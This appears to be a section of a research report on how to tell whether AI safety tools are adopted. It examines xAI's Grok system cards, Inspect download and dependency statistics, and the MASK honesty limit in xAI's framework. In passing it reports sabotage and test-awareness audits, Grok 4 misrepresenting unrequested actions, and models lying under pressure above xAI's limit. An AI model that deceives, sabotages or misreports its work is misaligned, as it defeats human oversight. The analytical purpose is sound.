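The audit tested for sabotage and awareness of being tested, and xAI had reported no results for either in its Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 cards. It had reported on lying under pressure, sycophancy and political bias in the Grok 4 card, and on the first two in the Grok 4.1 card. By the definition used here, adding the sabotage and awareness tests is a change in what xAI tests for, unless it had already been running similar tests privately. The change also followed the release, since xAI named a version of Petri that Anthropic had published only that January.

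Whether xAI would have built a sabotage test without Petri is a separate question. xAI may also have had a particular reason to look at Petri, because Anthropic tested Grok 4 for both Petri releases and published the results. In January, Anthropic reported that Grok 4 took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them more often than any other model in the test. If those results got xAI's attention, then some of the influence that people usually credit to giving away the software came from publishing a rival's scores. Oddly, xAI's own table has no row for deceiving users. xAI measured dishonesty with a modified version of the MASK benchmark instead.

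The card doesn't show that the audit affected the release. Grok 4.20's rate of agentic misuse with a hostile system prompt was twice Grok 4's, which xAI described as a side effect of the model following such prompts more closely. xAI released the model because it judged that, with safeguards, Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier generations. xAI also wrote that it would continue refining its auditing method "in future releases", which suggests it plans to use the method routinely, but a single card is only evidence of one-off use.

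### Whose use counts

A tool can appear in system cards because its maker, an outside tester, or another developer used it. These uses differ greatly as evidence of whether the tool's release changed developer practice.

| User and tool | Timing | Change in a developer's practice after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated audits of Claude | Began before the release | No, because Anthropic already had the tool |
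| AI Security Institute, Petri | Began before the release | No, unless a developer acted on the results |
| xAI, Inspect for Cybench | After the release | Possibly; xAI might have run Cybench anyway |
| Anthropic, Inspect as the base for Petri | After the release | In its software; unclear for its tests |
| xAI, audit built from Petri 2.0 | After the release | Yes, on the evidence of one card |

Use of a tool by its maker is usually the easiest kind to find and the least informative. A count of frontier developers that use Petri would start at one on the day of release, because Anthropic made it and already used it. Anthropic may have benefited later if outsiders contributed better scenarios, but that would have improved an existing practice.

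Anthropic reports that Petri became a major part of how the institute tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Better outside tests can affect what a developer does, but evidence of that would be a change the developer made in response. A mention of the institute's testing in a system card doesn't show such a change. The institute also got its first copy of Petri privately, so the public release didn't prompt it to start using the tool.

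Anthropic chose Inspect because it could connect Petri to most providers' models, the kind of engineering that the institute hoped to save others from repeating. This is good evidence that a government's free tool was useful to a frontier developer, though it is easy to overlook because it appears in a software announcement and not in a table of test results. Apollo Research's switch to Inspect is similar evidence from a testing company.

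### Three explanations for the missing audit

The Grok 4.5 card of July 2026 and the Grok 4.6 card of August do not include the audit. It may have appeared once more in a card for Grok 4.3, since Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4.3* refers to a separate xAI card for that model.

Both reference lists include a note that they omit internal evaluations. This doesn't explain the gap, even though xAI called its auditing tool internal, because xAI adds in the Grok 4.5 card that it describes internal evaluations "in place", meaning where it reports their results. It does this for HackerBench, its private set of hacking tasks, and for several others. Neither card describes an alignment audit. xAI also didn't remove one when it revised the Grok 4.5 card on 20 July, since the original version's table of contents doesn't list one.

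xAI may have dropped the audit. A lot had changed at the company: according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Grok 4.5 was its first release since going public and acquiring the coding startup Cursor. Releases were also coming quickly, with only 29 days between the dates of the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards, and an audit with handwritten scenarios takes time. On the other hand, xAI was now selling a model that could do long tasks on its own, so there was more reason to test for sabotage than before.

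Alternatively, xAI may have kept the audit and stopped publishing it. xAI opens the Grok 4.20 card by promising to assess the model's safety, but describes the primary purpose of the next two cards as detailing capabilities. Those two are much longer (28 and 41 pages, up from 8), but most of the added pages are about coding, engineering and office work. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated two weeks before the Grok 4.5 card, still lists loss of control among the risks the company assesses. It would be a little strange for xAI to reaffirm that and abandon the most relevant test in the same month, though companies do fall short of their frameworks.

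xAI certainly has results that it leaves out of a model's own card or produces later. In the Grok 4.6 card it gives Grok 4.5's scores on StrongREJECT (1.5%), on the cybersecurity part of WMDP (83.2%) and on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications (35.2%). None of these is in the Grok 4.5 card. Either xAI had them in July and didn't print them, or it went back and tested the older model for comparison.

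The remaining possibility is that xAI replaced the audit with other tests. This works for some of what the audit measured but not for all of it:

| Measured in the Grok 4.20 audit | Nearest tests in the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards |
|---|---|
| Help with misuse | Refusal tests, jailbreaks and HackerBench; Grok 4.6 adds longer attacks over many turns |
| Validating delusions | A sycophancy test in which the user suggests a wrong answer |
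| Sabotage of the user or xAI | None |
| Awareness of being tested | None |

The Grok 4.5 card also includes a new internal test of whether the model claims to have done work it did not do. This is a useful test of honesty, but it does not replace a sabotage test. It is arguably closer to what Anthropic had criticised in Grok 4 than anything in the April audit.

How much the silence should change a reader's mind depends on the disclosure rate, the share of developers using a tool that say so in public. Let p be the probability, before reading the card, that xAI still runs the audit, and let q be the probability that it would report the audit if it did. If the card has no audit, the probability that xAI still runs it becomes

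p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 70%. If xAI would report the audit 80% of the time, not finding it in the card lowers the probability to 0.14 / 0.44, or 32%. If xAI would report it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.56 / 0.86, or 65%. These inputs are invented, but they show why two readers of the same card can reasonably disagree.

On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises detailed cards for each frontier model, covering safety evaluations among other things, and it had already published the audit once, including a bad result. Those facts suggest that q is high, though the shift in the cards' purpose suggests a lower value. The audit's absence from the Grok 4.6 card adds less evidence than its absence from the Grok 4.5 card, because the two cards follow almost the same outline. Whoever left the audit out of that outline probably made one decision, so it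 would be a mistake to treat the cards as independent observations.

Complete replacement seems the least likely explanation, but the cards don't show whether xAI dropped the audit or kept it private. A researcher coding these cards should therefore record "audit not reported" and reserve "tool abandoned" for cases with better evidence.

### Evidence that would settle it

If a later card included audit results for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, they would show that xAI still had the tool, but not that it had used it before releasing those models. The April table has the same problem. It includes rates for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, which came out before Petri 2.0 existed, so xAI must have run that version of the audit after releasing them. The next card to check is the one for Grok 4.7, which xAI released in September. Infobae's *SpaceX AI de Elon Musk lanza Grok 4.7 con mejoras en programación* (2026) mentions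 results on malicious hacking requests and biosecurity, but a launch story is unlikely to include a sabotage rate.

Audits published by outside testers could also help. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to audit for deceptive and scheming behaviour. In the Grok 4.6 card, it mentions outside evaluators only for hacking. If one of them published a sabotage audit of Grok 4.5 or 4.6 done at xAI's request, that would suggest xAI had moved the work outside the company, which would count as replacement even though the cards don't show it.

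Dated test logs would be better than any of these, because they could show which software xAI ran, on which version of the model, and whether it did so before launch. Without logs, someone could ask xAI's staff whether they audited Grok 4.5 for sabotage before its release, and with what software. If they said no, that would mean xAI had dropped the test. Otherwise, knowing whether they still used the tool built from Petri would distinguish between the other two explanations.

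## Package downloads and dependency records

Package records cover far more developers than system cards do, but they rarely identify those developers, and download totals can be much larger than the number of users. Inspect had more than 115 million downloads by 21 September 2026. The latest month's downloads could have come from over three million people or from a few hundred automated test systems.

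### How PyPI counts a download

Most free Python software, including Inspect, is on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. When someone asks for a package, an installer such as pip works out which files are needed and requests each one. Fastly, a company that keeps copies of the files on servers around the world, handles and logs the requests. In *Publicly Queryable Statistics*, Stufft (2016) announced Linehaul, the program that moves every logged download into a public database at Google.

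*Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, lists what each download record contains: the time, the package and its version, the Python version, and the program that made the request. The record doesn't include a name or employer, since nobody needs an account to download from PyPI.

A download is one request for one file. Someone who installs Inspect on a laptop, an office computer and a cloud server adds three downloads, while someone who installs it once and runs it every day for a year adds one. Reinstalling the same version on the same computer usually adds none, because pip keeps a copy in a local cache.

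PyPI doesn't display download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide calls them highly inaccurate and not particularly useful, since a heavily downloaded project isn't necessarily a good one. Several other websites publish totals and charts from PyPI's public download data, and they differ in which requests they leave out.

### What inflates the count

Continuous integration (CI) is the best-known source of extra downloads. A CI system rebuilds and tests a project whenever its code changes, often on a machine that starts empty. Unless someone has set up a cache, it downloads every package again.

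Two installers, pip and the newer uv, report whether they seem to be running in continuous integration (CI), so researchers can estimate CI's share of downloads. In a forum discussion, *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, one participant remembered measuring that share at more than 80% of all PyPI traffic, but the slide from the relevant talk showed 27%. Another found that CI made up 10% to 30% of monthly downloads for Wagtail, a web publishing system, and 20% to 50% for FastAPI, a toolkit for web services.

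These shares probably understate automation, because the installers look for certain settings that CI services usually make and other automated jobs may lack. In *PyPI in the face*, Estève examined scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. It had about 100 million downloads a month, while its website had 1.2 million visitors. Only 10% to 15% of the downloads had the CI flag, but more than half of one day's downloads came from Amazon Linux, an operating system used mostly on Amazon's cloud servers. The most downloaded release in 2025 dated from 25 December 2021. Estève guesses that automated cloud jobs account for much of this, but labels the guess highly hypothetical.

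Download counts can be inconsistent with known dependencies. Scikit-learn can't run without the package joblib, so joblib should have at least as many downloads. But in May 2025, joblib had 87 million downloads and scikit-learn had 102 million. Estève lists several possible reasons for the discrepancy but doesn't settle on one.

Mirrors, which copy PyPI onto other servers, also add downloads, because a full mirror fetches every new file regardless of demand. This barely affects the counts for popular packages but can greatly inflate those for new ones. On one day that a forum participant sampled, bandersnatch, a common mirroring program, made only 0.23% of all requests. But Estève's figures for skore, a recently launched companion to scikit-learn, show that bandersnatch made 771 of its 2,214 downloads in March 2025, while the installers pip and uv together made 642, or 29%. By June, the installers'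 share was 72%. A new safety tool could therefore collect a couple of thousand downloads in a month with very few users.

Frequent releases inflate download counts further. PyPI Stats' *FAQs* note that mirror downloads jump on the day a new version comes out. A new version also makes cached copies out of date. Inspect's developers published 25 versions in the 90 days to 20 September 2026, or one every three or four days. A tool updated twice a year would have fewer downloads with the same number of users.

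### What hides use

Many organisations run private mirrors for speed or security. A mirror downloads a file from PyPI once and then serves it to everyone in the organisation. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors don't report these later downloads, so PyPI's download counts don't show how many people received the file.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has an unusually strong reason to run its own package repository. The network that controls its accelerators has no outside connection, so staff can't install anything there directly from PyPI. The repository serves both that network and CERN's ordinary one. A package could be installed on hundreds of CERN machines while PyPI logged only the repository's requests.

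(CERN also hosts a web page about Inspect, complete with version history, which could easily mislead someone looking for users. According to PyPI's *simple-repository-browser*, the site is a demonstration of software for browsing package indexes, and the software shows PyPI's contents by default. CERN counted 644,377 packages in the demonstration's index, so Inspect's presence there means nothing.)

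A frontier developer that keeps its models on an isolated network would have the same reason to run a mirror. If that mirror fetched each new version of Inspect once, it would have added 25 downloads to the count in the 90 days to 20 September, no matter how many tests the developer's staff ran. A student project whose uncached CI ran 20 times a day would have added 1,800 over the same period. Large companies can afford engineers to set up caches and mirrors, so the download count is probably least reliable for the developers whose practice matters most.

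PyPI has no record of use when people copy a tool's source code from GitHub and work from the copy. Petri's users had to do something like this at first, because the earliest release that PyPI (2026) lists under the name inspect-petri is version 3.0.0, from 4 April 2026. PyPI's *Inspect Petri* page still directs anyone who wants version 2.0 to GitHub. xAI published its audit based on Petri 2.0 only three days after the first PyPI release. This package had no downloads in Petri's first six months, although Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and xAI all used the tool in that time.

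### Inspect's 115 million downloads

pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* (2026), a page on one of the statistics sites, had these figures on 21 September:

| Period | Downloads |
|---|---|
| All time | 115,513,499 |
| Last 30 days | 3,685,829 |
| Last 24 hours | about 55,000 |
| Last quarter, version 0.3.207 only | 1.5 million (6.2% of the quarter) |
| Last 90 days, "selected total" | 48.14 million |

The page lists version 0.3.225, from May, as the latest, but its download figures include version 0.3.259, which came out on 16 August. The figures are evidently newer than the description above them.

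The "selected total" is also about twice what it should be. If 1.5 million downloads were 6.2% of the quarter's total, that total was about 24 million (1.5 / 0.062), and the page's figures for individual versions add up to 23.8 million. The chart has two series selected, one for all versions and one for versions that begin with "0.". Every version of Inspect begins with "0.", so both series count the same downloads, and the page seems to add them together. The same doubling appears on pepy.tech's page for *pypackageinspector*, a tiny, unrelated package. Its four versions had 339 downloads in the quarter, and its selected total is 678.

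With the corrected total, recent downloads appear to have fallen sharply, which the all-time figure does not show. Subtracting the last 30 days from the quarter leaves about 20.4 million downloads for the previous 60 days, or 10.2 million per 30 days. The last 30 days had 3.69 million, about 36% of that rate. DepScope's *inspect-ai* (2026), on another statistics site, supports the higher earlier rate. It lists 3.33 million downloads for a single week in July, nearly as many as pepy.tech later counted in a month.

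A few heavy automated users could have caused the summer fall of two-thirds in Inspect's downloads by switching on a cache or finishing a project, and August holidays may have contributed. It is unlikely that two-thirds of its users stopped using it. A few heavy users could also have caused the earlier rise. In September 2025, ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* page recorded 1.94 million downloads in a month. The latest month is 90% above that figure, while DepScope's week in July, scaled to 30 days, is more than seven times higher. An organisation that wanted to show growth could choose the second comparison, since both are arithmetically correct.

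A single day is an even worse guide. The 55,000 downloads came on a Sunday, and the average day that month had about 123,000.

The versions that people downloaded are more informative. Version 0.3.207 was the most popular in the quarter, although it came out on 16 April and UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists dozens of later releases. The pepy.tech page names the eight most downloaded versions and groups the rest as "Other", with 18.9 million downloads. The eighth version had 293,700 downloads, so no version in "Other" can have had more than that. Of the 25 versions that came out during the quarter, 23 are in "Other", and together they account for at most 6.8 million of its downloads. At least 12.1 million therefore went to older versions, as did another 3 million among the eight named ones. In total, at least 15 million of the 24 million downloads, or more than 60%,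 were of versions that had been replaced before the quarter began.

First-time users of Inspect normally get the newest version. Old versions go mostly to projects that pin a particular version in their settings, to mirrors, and to installers that try one version after another to find a compatible set. So most of the quarter's downloads probably didn't come from new people trying Inspect. Some may still reflect serious use, because a team comparing scores across models has a good reason not to change its test software.

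How few users could produce these numbers? Suppose a project tests each code change on ten combinations of operating system and Python version, and its developers make 50 changes a day. Without a cache, that is 500 fresh installs a day. The whole 30-day figure would then need only 246 such pipelines:

246 × 500 × 30 = 3,690,000

A single large organisation could have that many. Just 33 would account for version 0.3.207's 1.5 million downloads over 90 days. At the other extreme, nearly 3.7 million people could each have installed Inspect once. The true figure is surely somewhere in between, but the download total doesn't show where.

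### Direct and indirect dependencies

The number of projects that depend on a tool is usually much smaller than its download count but more useful, because a researcher can look up who owns a public project.

A direct dependency is one that a project's developers list themselves. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the November release of the Inspect Evals benchmark collection, requires Inspect version 0.3.285 or later. An indirect dependency is one that another package requires. A project that lists Inspect Evals also depends indirectly on Inspect, even if its developers don't know about Inspect.

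Indirect dependencies can keep a package's downloads high long after people have stopped choosing it. Estève's example is six, a package that helps code run on both Python 2 and Python 3. It was still among PyPI's 20 most downloaded packages in 2025, 15 years after the last major version of Python 2, because a popular package for handling dates still required it and many other popular packages required the date package. Direct dependencies are better evidence that somebody decided to use a safety tool.

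An index finds dependencies by reading the requirement lists that packages and code repositories publish. It can't read private repositories, where frontier developers keep their testing code and most companies keep their products. It may also miss tools that developers need only for testing. A chatbot doesn't need Inspect to run, so its developers might put Inspect in a separate list of optional packages or install it by hand. Including optional packages can greatly change an index's count. Inspect's September release has 41 required dependencies, while DepScope counted 105 for a July release by including optional ones.

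Developers also use packages that they never list. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADK Arena*, studied 51 Python frameworks for building AI agents and looked for cases where one framework used another. They compared the published requirement lists with the code itself, leaving out tests and examples:

| Connection between two frameworks | Number |
|---|---|
| Listed as a requirement and used in the code | 6 |
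| Used in the code but not listed | 40 |
| Listed but not used in the code | 8 |

The code used another framework in 46 cases, but the requirement lists showed only six of them (13%). The lists contained 14 connections, eight of which were not real uses. These error rates may be higher than for most software, because agent frameworks often include optional connectors for their rivals' products. Still, an index based only on requirement lists can miss real users and count projects that are not users.

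### How an index found no users of Inspect

Inspect has nearly two million monthly downloads, but its ecosyste.ms page lists 0 dependent packages and 0 dependent repositories. Petri and Inspect Evals both run on Inspect, so the zeros do not mean that nobody builds with it.

Part of the explanation is that ecosyste.ms last updated the page on 5 September 2025, a month before Anthropic released Petri. The page shows only that it was updated "9 months ago", but the exact date is in the underlying data, which ecosyste.ms also publishes. Petri was also not on PyPI until April 2026, which would have kept it out of any count of dependent packages, though not necessarily out of a count of repositories.

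The date doesn't fully explain the zero, because Inspect Evals had existed since 2024. The page also displays a requirements file that lists Inspect, from an example in Inspect's own repository. An index might reasonably ignore a project's references to itself, but it should have found others. It may have missed them because of a spelling difference. The package is "inspect-ai" on PyPI, while both that example and Inspect Evals write "inspect_ai". PyPI treats the two names as the same, but an index that compared them character by character would find no match.

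Another possibility is that ecosyste.ms had not yet read the relevant files. Its data show that it last read Inspect's own requirements in April 2024, more than 16 months before the update. If it had been equally slow with other repositories, it would have missed any project that began using Inspect after April 2024.

Huang and colleagues found the same problem in GitHub's own records, which they consider unreliable for frameworks less than a year old. Google's agent framework had no indexed dependents, but a search of requirement files in public repositories found about 4,900 mentions of it. OpenAI's had about 4,200. Their table lists these frameworks as "NA" instead of zero, which is correct because the index was still incomplete.

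### Stars

GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. Stars are easy to count, and each one comes from an account. But starring takes one click, and the user may never install the software.

Huang and colleagues collected stars and downloads for their 51 frameworks in April 2026, along with the number of public repositories that depend on each framework and mentions in requirement files:

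| Framework | Stars | Monthly downloads | Dependent repositories | Mentions in requirement files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 135,200 | 233.1 million | 279,700 | 32,000 |
| MetaGPT | 67,500 | 42,000 | 122 | 150 |
| AutoGen | 57,500 | 1.4 million | 4,100 | 2,000 |
| Google ADK | 19,300 | 6.4 million | Not indexed | 4,900 |
| Anthropic SDK | 3,300 | 103.8 million | 50,000 | 22,900 |

MetaGPT ranked second in stars but had fewer than one download per star each month, while Anthropic's software kit ranked second in downloads and had more than 31,000 per star. Huang and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT attracted researchers who never used it in products, and that Anthropic's kit is infrastructure that other packages install, so people rarely think to star it. They describe downloads as a measure of production use, but this overstates what downloads show because much of the traffic is automated.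 The two columns on the right are better evidence because they also put Anthropic's kit far ahead of MetaGPT and don't depend on how often packages are reinstalled.

Inspect looks more like Anthropic's kit. *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai*, a listing from June 2026, shows 2,170 stars for Inspect, about 1/31 of MetaGPT's total in April. In its latest month, Inspect had nearly 90 times as many downloads as MetaGPT. A funder that ranked tools by stars would place Inspect well below projects that hardly anyone installs.

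People can also buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) examined 18,617 repositories that appeared to have had fake-star campaigns, involving about 301,000 accounts. Nothing suggests that anyone has bought stars for a safety tool, but a sudden jump in stars needs checking before anyone treats it as a sign of interest. A script can also inflate download counts by requesting a file repeatedly, which doesn't require fake accounts.

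### Downloads without CI

A researcher can improve on the public totals by querying the database behind them, which Google allows for free up to a monthly limit. A sensible query would keep only requests from ordinary installers, drop those with the CI flag, and break down the rest by version and operating system. If most of the remaining requests were for one old version on one kind of cloud server, that would suggest they came from a few automated systems rather than a broad group of users.

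Ready-made filters vary in what they remove. A commercial site, also called PyPI Stats, offers an "Exclude CI/CD" switch that removes downloads by known mirrors and a few specialised tools. But it leaves in downloads made with ordinary pip or uv, which most CI systems use, according to the site.

Forum participants found that CI accounted for 10% to 50% of downloads for some other packages. If Inspect's share were in that range, removing CI downloads would cut the 30-day figure from 3.69 million to between 1.8 and 3.3 million. That would still be a count of installs, including an unknown number from other automation. Scikit-learn had only 1.2 website visitors for every 100 downloads. The same ratio would give Inspect about 44,000 users, but there is no particular reason to think the ratio is the same, or that website visitors are a good measure of users.

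The filtered count is most useful for following one package over time. Estève thinks it is misleading to compare two packages by downloads, or to attribute a rise in a package's downloads to a particular action. A tool's developers might credit a launch or a training course for an increase that a single new CI pipeline could have caused.

### Distinct dependent repositories

Counting the public projects that use a tool avoids the reinstallation problem, since each project counts once no matter how often it downloads the tool. Because indexes miss so much, the researcher should combine an index with a search of requirement files and code, as Huang and colleagues did. Copies of the same repository should count once, and abandoned projects and tutorials should go in a separate group.

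The researcher should then group the projects by owner. PyPI's *JJ Allaire* page lists 15 packages by Inspect's creator, 12 of which are companions to Inspect or Petri. Most would probably appear as dependents of Inspect in a complete index, but they come from the small group that makes Inspect. Independent projects are better evidence. UK AI Security Institute staff keep a list of software that extends Inspect, including tools from Transluce, Fulcrum Research, Arcadia and Anthropic.

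Anthropic is the only frontier developer among those four, and a count by owner could miss it. The institute's list credits Petri to Anthropic, but the code is now in a repository that belongs to Meridian Labs. A researcher who grouped repositories by current owner would credit Petri to Meridian, and Anthropic might drop out of the count without changing how it tests Claude. Recording who owned each project when it first listed Inspect would solve this.

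For the more promising projects, the continuous integration (CI) settings are worth checking and are often public. A safety test that runs every time the code changes is good evidence of routine use, unlike a listed dependency that the code never uses.

### Contributions from developers' staff

People who use a tool seriously tend to find its faults. On GitHub, they can report a problem by opening an "issue" or propose a change to the code in a "pull request". Either takes more effort than starring the repository and usually means the person has run the software. If several employees of a frontier developer do this over many months, their employer probably uses the tool, and their issues and pull requests may show what it uses the tool for.

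By September 2025, ecosyste.ms had counted 192 people who had opened issues on Inspect and 155 who had made pull requests. Most of the pull requests came from a few accounts, so the count of 155 makes the community look broader than it was. Two accounts, evidently both Allaire's, made 655 of the 1,613 pull requests (41%), and the 15 most active accounts, one of them a bot, made 82%. Several others in that group have the names of British government bodies in their usernames. The remaining 140 or so accounts made about two pull requests each, so any contributions from frontier developers came either from these accounts or from more active ones that don't name an employer.

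Identifying contributors' employers takes manual work. Some contributors use a company email address or name their employer on their profile, but many do neither. People also change jobs, so the researcher needs to know where they worked at the time. Even then, an employee may be contributing to a personal project. Some companies also restrict what staff can post in public, so finding no contributions from a company is weak evidence that it doesn't use the tool.

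Changes in a project's rules can also affect the number of contributors. The maintainers of Inspect Evals now accept pull requests only from people they have approved. A later fall in contributors would not mean fewer developers were using the benchmarks. The number of issues would be the better measure, because anyone can still open one, and the maintainers ask people who report a fault to upload logs from the test run.

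Issues can reveal a user before any other public record does. In early September 2025, an ecosyste.ms page listed the accounts that had opened the most issues on Inspect. One of them, with 11 issues, has the same name as the developer credited with Petri's releases on PyPI. Anthropic had not yet announced Petri, and the page listed no projects that depended on Inspect. The PyPI releases give a personal Gmail address, so a search for Anthropic email addresses would probably have missed the connection.

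## References to tools in safety frameworks and regulation

A safety framework sets out a developer's commitments for models it has not yet built, whereas system cards and package records describe what has already happened. The commitments include which tests the developer will run and sometimes what score would stop a release. A framework does not prove that anyone ran the tests, so a researcher also needs the later system cards to check whether the developer kept its commitments.

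### Four strengths of reference

References to tools in frameworks differ a lot in how much they commit the developer to. From weakest to strongest:

1. Example of a possible test: the developer names a tool that it may use. It breaks no promise if it never does.
2. Named test: the developer states that it uses the tool, so outsiders can check later cards for a result.
3. Named test with a threshold: the developer also gives a score that matters, but not what happens when a model crosses it.
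4. Threshold that blocks release: the developer will release a model only if its score is on the right side of the line.

Some frameworks fall below the first level because they mention only types of test, such as "benchmarks" or "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

A single document can refer to the same tool with different levels of commitment. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) listed MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, among benchmarks it "may use". One page later, it made a MASK score a condition of deployment. A coder who read only as far as the list would have recorded the weakest kind of reference instead of the strongest.

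### How MASK became a release limit

MASK has about 1,000 public questions. According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a post presenting the test, it covers situations where people expect honesty, such as professional communication and the reporting of statistics. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer, then asks separately what the model believes and compares the two. xAI calculates the dishonesty rate as the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

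When a rate has a limit, the choice of denominator can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicts them on 430. Its contradiction rate is 43% of all questions, but 54% of the questions on which it has consistent beliefs. It would pass a 50% limit on the first measure and fail on the second.

xAI first proposed a MASK limit in February 2025. In a draft framework, xAI (2025) gave example limits for seven public benchmarks, all of them placeholders. It published the final framework on 20 August, the same day as its card for Grok 4:

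| Benchmark | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4's score | Limit in the August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60% | None |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 87% | None |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 50% | 76% | None |
| BioLP-bench (laboratory procedures) | 20% | 47% | None |
| Cybench | 30% | 43% | None |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | 79% | None |
| MASK | Below 50% | 43% | Below 50% |

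The only limit that xAI kept was the only one that Grok 4's published scores met. The first six scores don't show that Grok 4 would have failed, though, because xAI measured them with safeguards switched off, and the draft had described the limits as a test of whether safeguards were adequate. xAI also didn't invent the 50% figure to suit Grok 4, because it had been the example since February. The August framework's one other numerical limit required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test.

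MASK was an odd choice for the only public benchmark with a limit. xAI used it to address loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or shut down. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on LessWrong two weeks later, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A model that writes a misleading press release would not necessarily resist shutdown. The limit was also lenient, because a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass.

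MASK is a published tool that entered xAI's policy, but xAI seems to have learned about it through a personal connection rather than its public release. xAI's draft cited the paper under a different title in February 2025, a month before the paper came out. Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, had been advising xAI on safety since 2023.

### Releases under the limit

The limit was in force from 20 August 2025 until xAI replaced the framework on 30 June 2026. xAI (2025) repeated it in a revision dated 30 December. During that time, xAI published these results:

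| Card | Model and setting | Version of MASK | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | Original | 43% | Yes |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Original | 71.9% | No |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Original | 47% | Yes |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | Original | 63% | No |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Original | 49% | Yes |
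| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | Original | 46% | Yes |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | Modified | 27% | Unknown on the original |

xAI released all of them, including the two that were over the limit. The first came only six days after the framework. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledges that the model was more dishonest than Grok 4, but argues that this is not a serious concern because the model is for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. That may well be a sensible judgment. But the framework has no exception for programming models, and xAI doesn't mention the limit in the card. The February draft did allow for cases where a release's benefits might outweigh the risk on a particular benchmark.

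Grok 4 Fast's results also depended heavily on the test settings. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adding a short instruction to be truthful cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without it. xAI left the instruction out of the model's standard system prompt and recommended it to developers who particularly need truthfulness. Yet in the framework published a month earlier, xAI listed telling its models not to deceive users as one of its safeguards. The limit did not specify which prompt or mode to test, so xAI could have reported any one of the four figures, but to its credit it reported them all.

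Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by about ten questions in 1,000. If those questions are a random sample of the situations MASK is meant to cover, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000)), so the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 52%. xAI says that training the model to be honest lowered its rate, but doesn't give the rate before that training. If it was above 50%, the limit may have prompted extra work that outsiders can't see. A developer that kept training until its model passed would probably get a result just under the limit, but such a result could also be a coincidence.

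Based on this record, the reference was at the fourth level as written but at about the second in practice. xAI ran the test on every model in the table, but no MASK score is publicly known to have delayed a release.

### Three versions of MASK

The headline rates fell from 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking to 27% for Grok 4.20 and 1.9% for Grok 4.6. Each figure comes from a different version of the test, so the drop doesn't show that xAI nearly eliminated lying in nine months.

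xAI ran the original MASK on Grok 4.1. For Grok 4.20, xAI used "a modified version" without describing the modification. It printed this result beside Grok 4's 43%, the same figure as in the August 2025 card, and concluded that the new model was significantly more honest. This is a fair comparison only if xAI tested Grok 4 again on the modified version and happened to get the same result.

For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI used "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. A reasonable argument for this is that an honesty test that penalises obvious fiction, such as an actor saying "I am the king of Denmark", will exaggerate how much a model deceives people. But many of the situations in MASK give the model a role by design, and a model that writes a false statement for a company's press office would still deceive the statement's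 readers. How many false answers the new rule exempts depends on how the grader distinguishes obvious fiction from role-play that deceives people, and xAI describes the rule in only one sentence.

The rule could account for nearly all of the fall. If a model contradicts its beliefs on 490 of 1,000 questions and the new grader classes 471 of those answers as role-play, the rate falls from 49% to 1.9% even though the model hasn't changed. Grok 4.6 could also be far more honest than Grok 4.1 and do well on any version of the test. Scoring one model both ways, for example by running the original test on Grok 4.6, would show how much of the fall comes from the rule. None of these cards includes such a comparison.

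The questions may have changed too. xAI says MASK-Rectified uses a dataset "derived from MASK" but doesn't give its size. Grok 4.5's rate was 0.67%, which would be 6.7 answers out of 1,000, so xAI must have used a different number of questions or averaged several runs.

The results for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are the closest to a real series, because xAI reports both under the same name in the same card. The rate nearly tripled, from 0.67% to a still small 1.9%, whereas the chart of headline figures would show only a steep decline.

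The correction for role-play might be consistent with MASK's intent. But xAI's framework set its limit on "MASK" without specifying a version, prompt or grading rule. When the company changed the test in April, the 50% limit no longer meant what it had in August. Anyone who writes a benchmark into a policy should specify all three, and publish scores on the old and new versions of the test whenever any of the three changes.

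### The limit disappears

xAI (2026) removed MASK from its framework on 30 June 2026, along with the limit and the name of every other public benchmark. The company now writes that it uses "a set of benchmarks" for loss of control and will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. One sentence shows how thorough the editing was. In December, xAI had written that it integrates outside standards into its benchmarks, with WMDP as an example. The June version keeps the sentence and drops the example. xAI does not explain these changes in the new framework.

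xAI kept running the tests. The next two model cards both report results for WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and MASK-Rectified, and the first calls the MASK result a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Some version of MASK appears in seven cards over twelve months, which counts as adoption by the definition used here, but a researcher who read only the frameworks would think that xAI had abandoned it in June.

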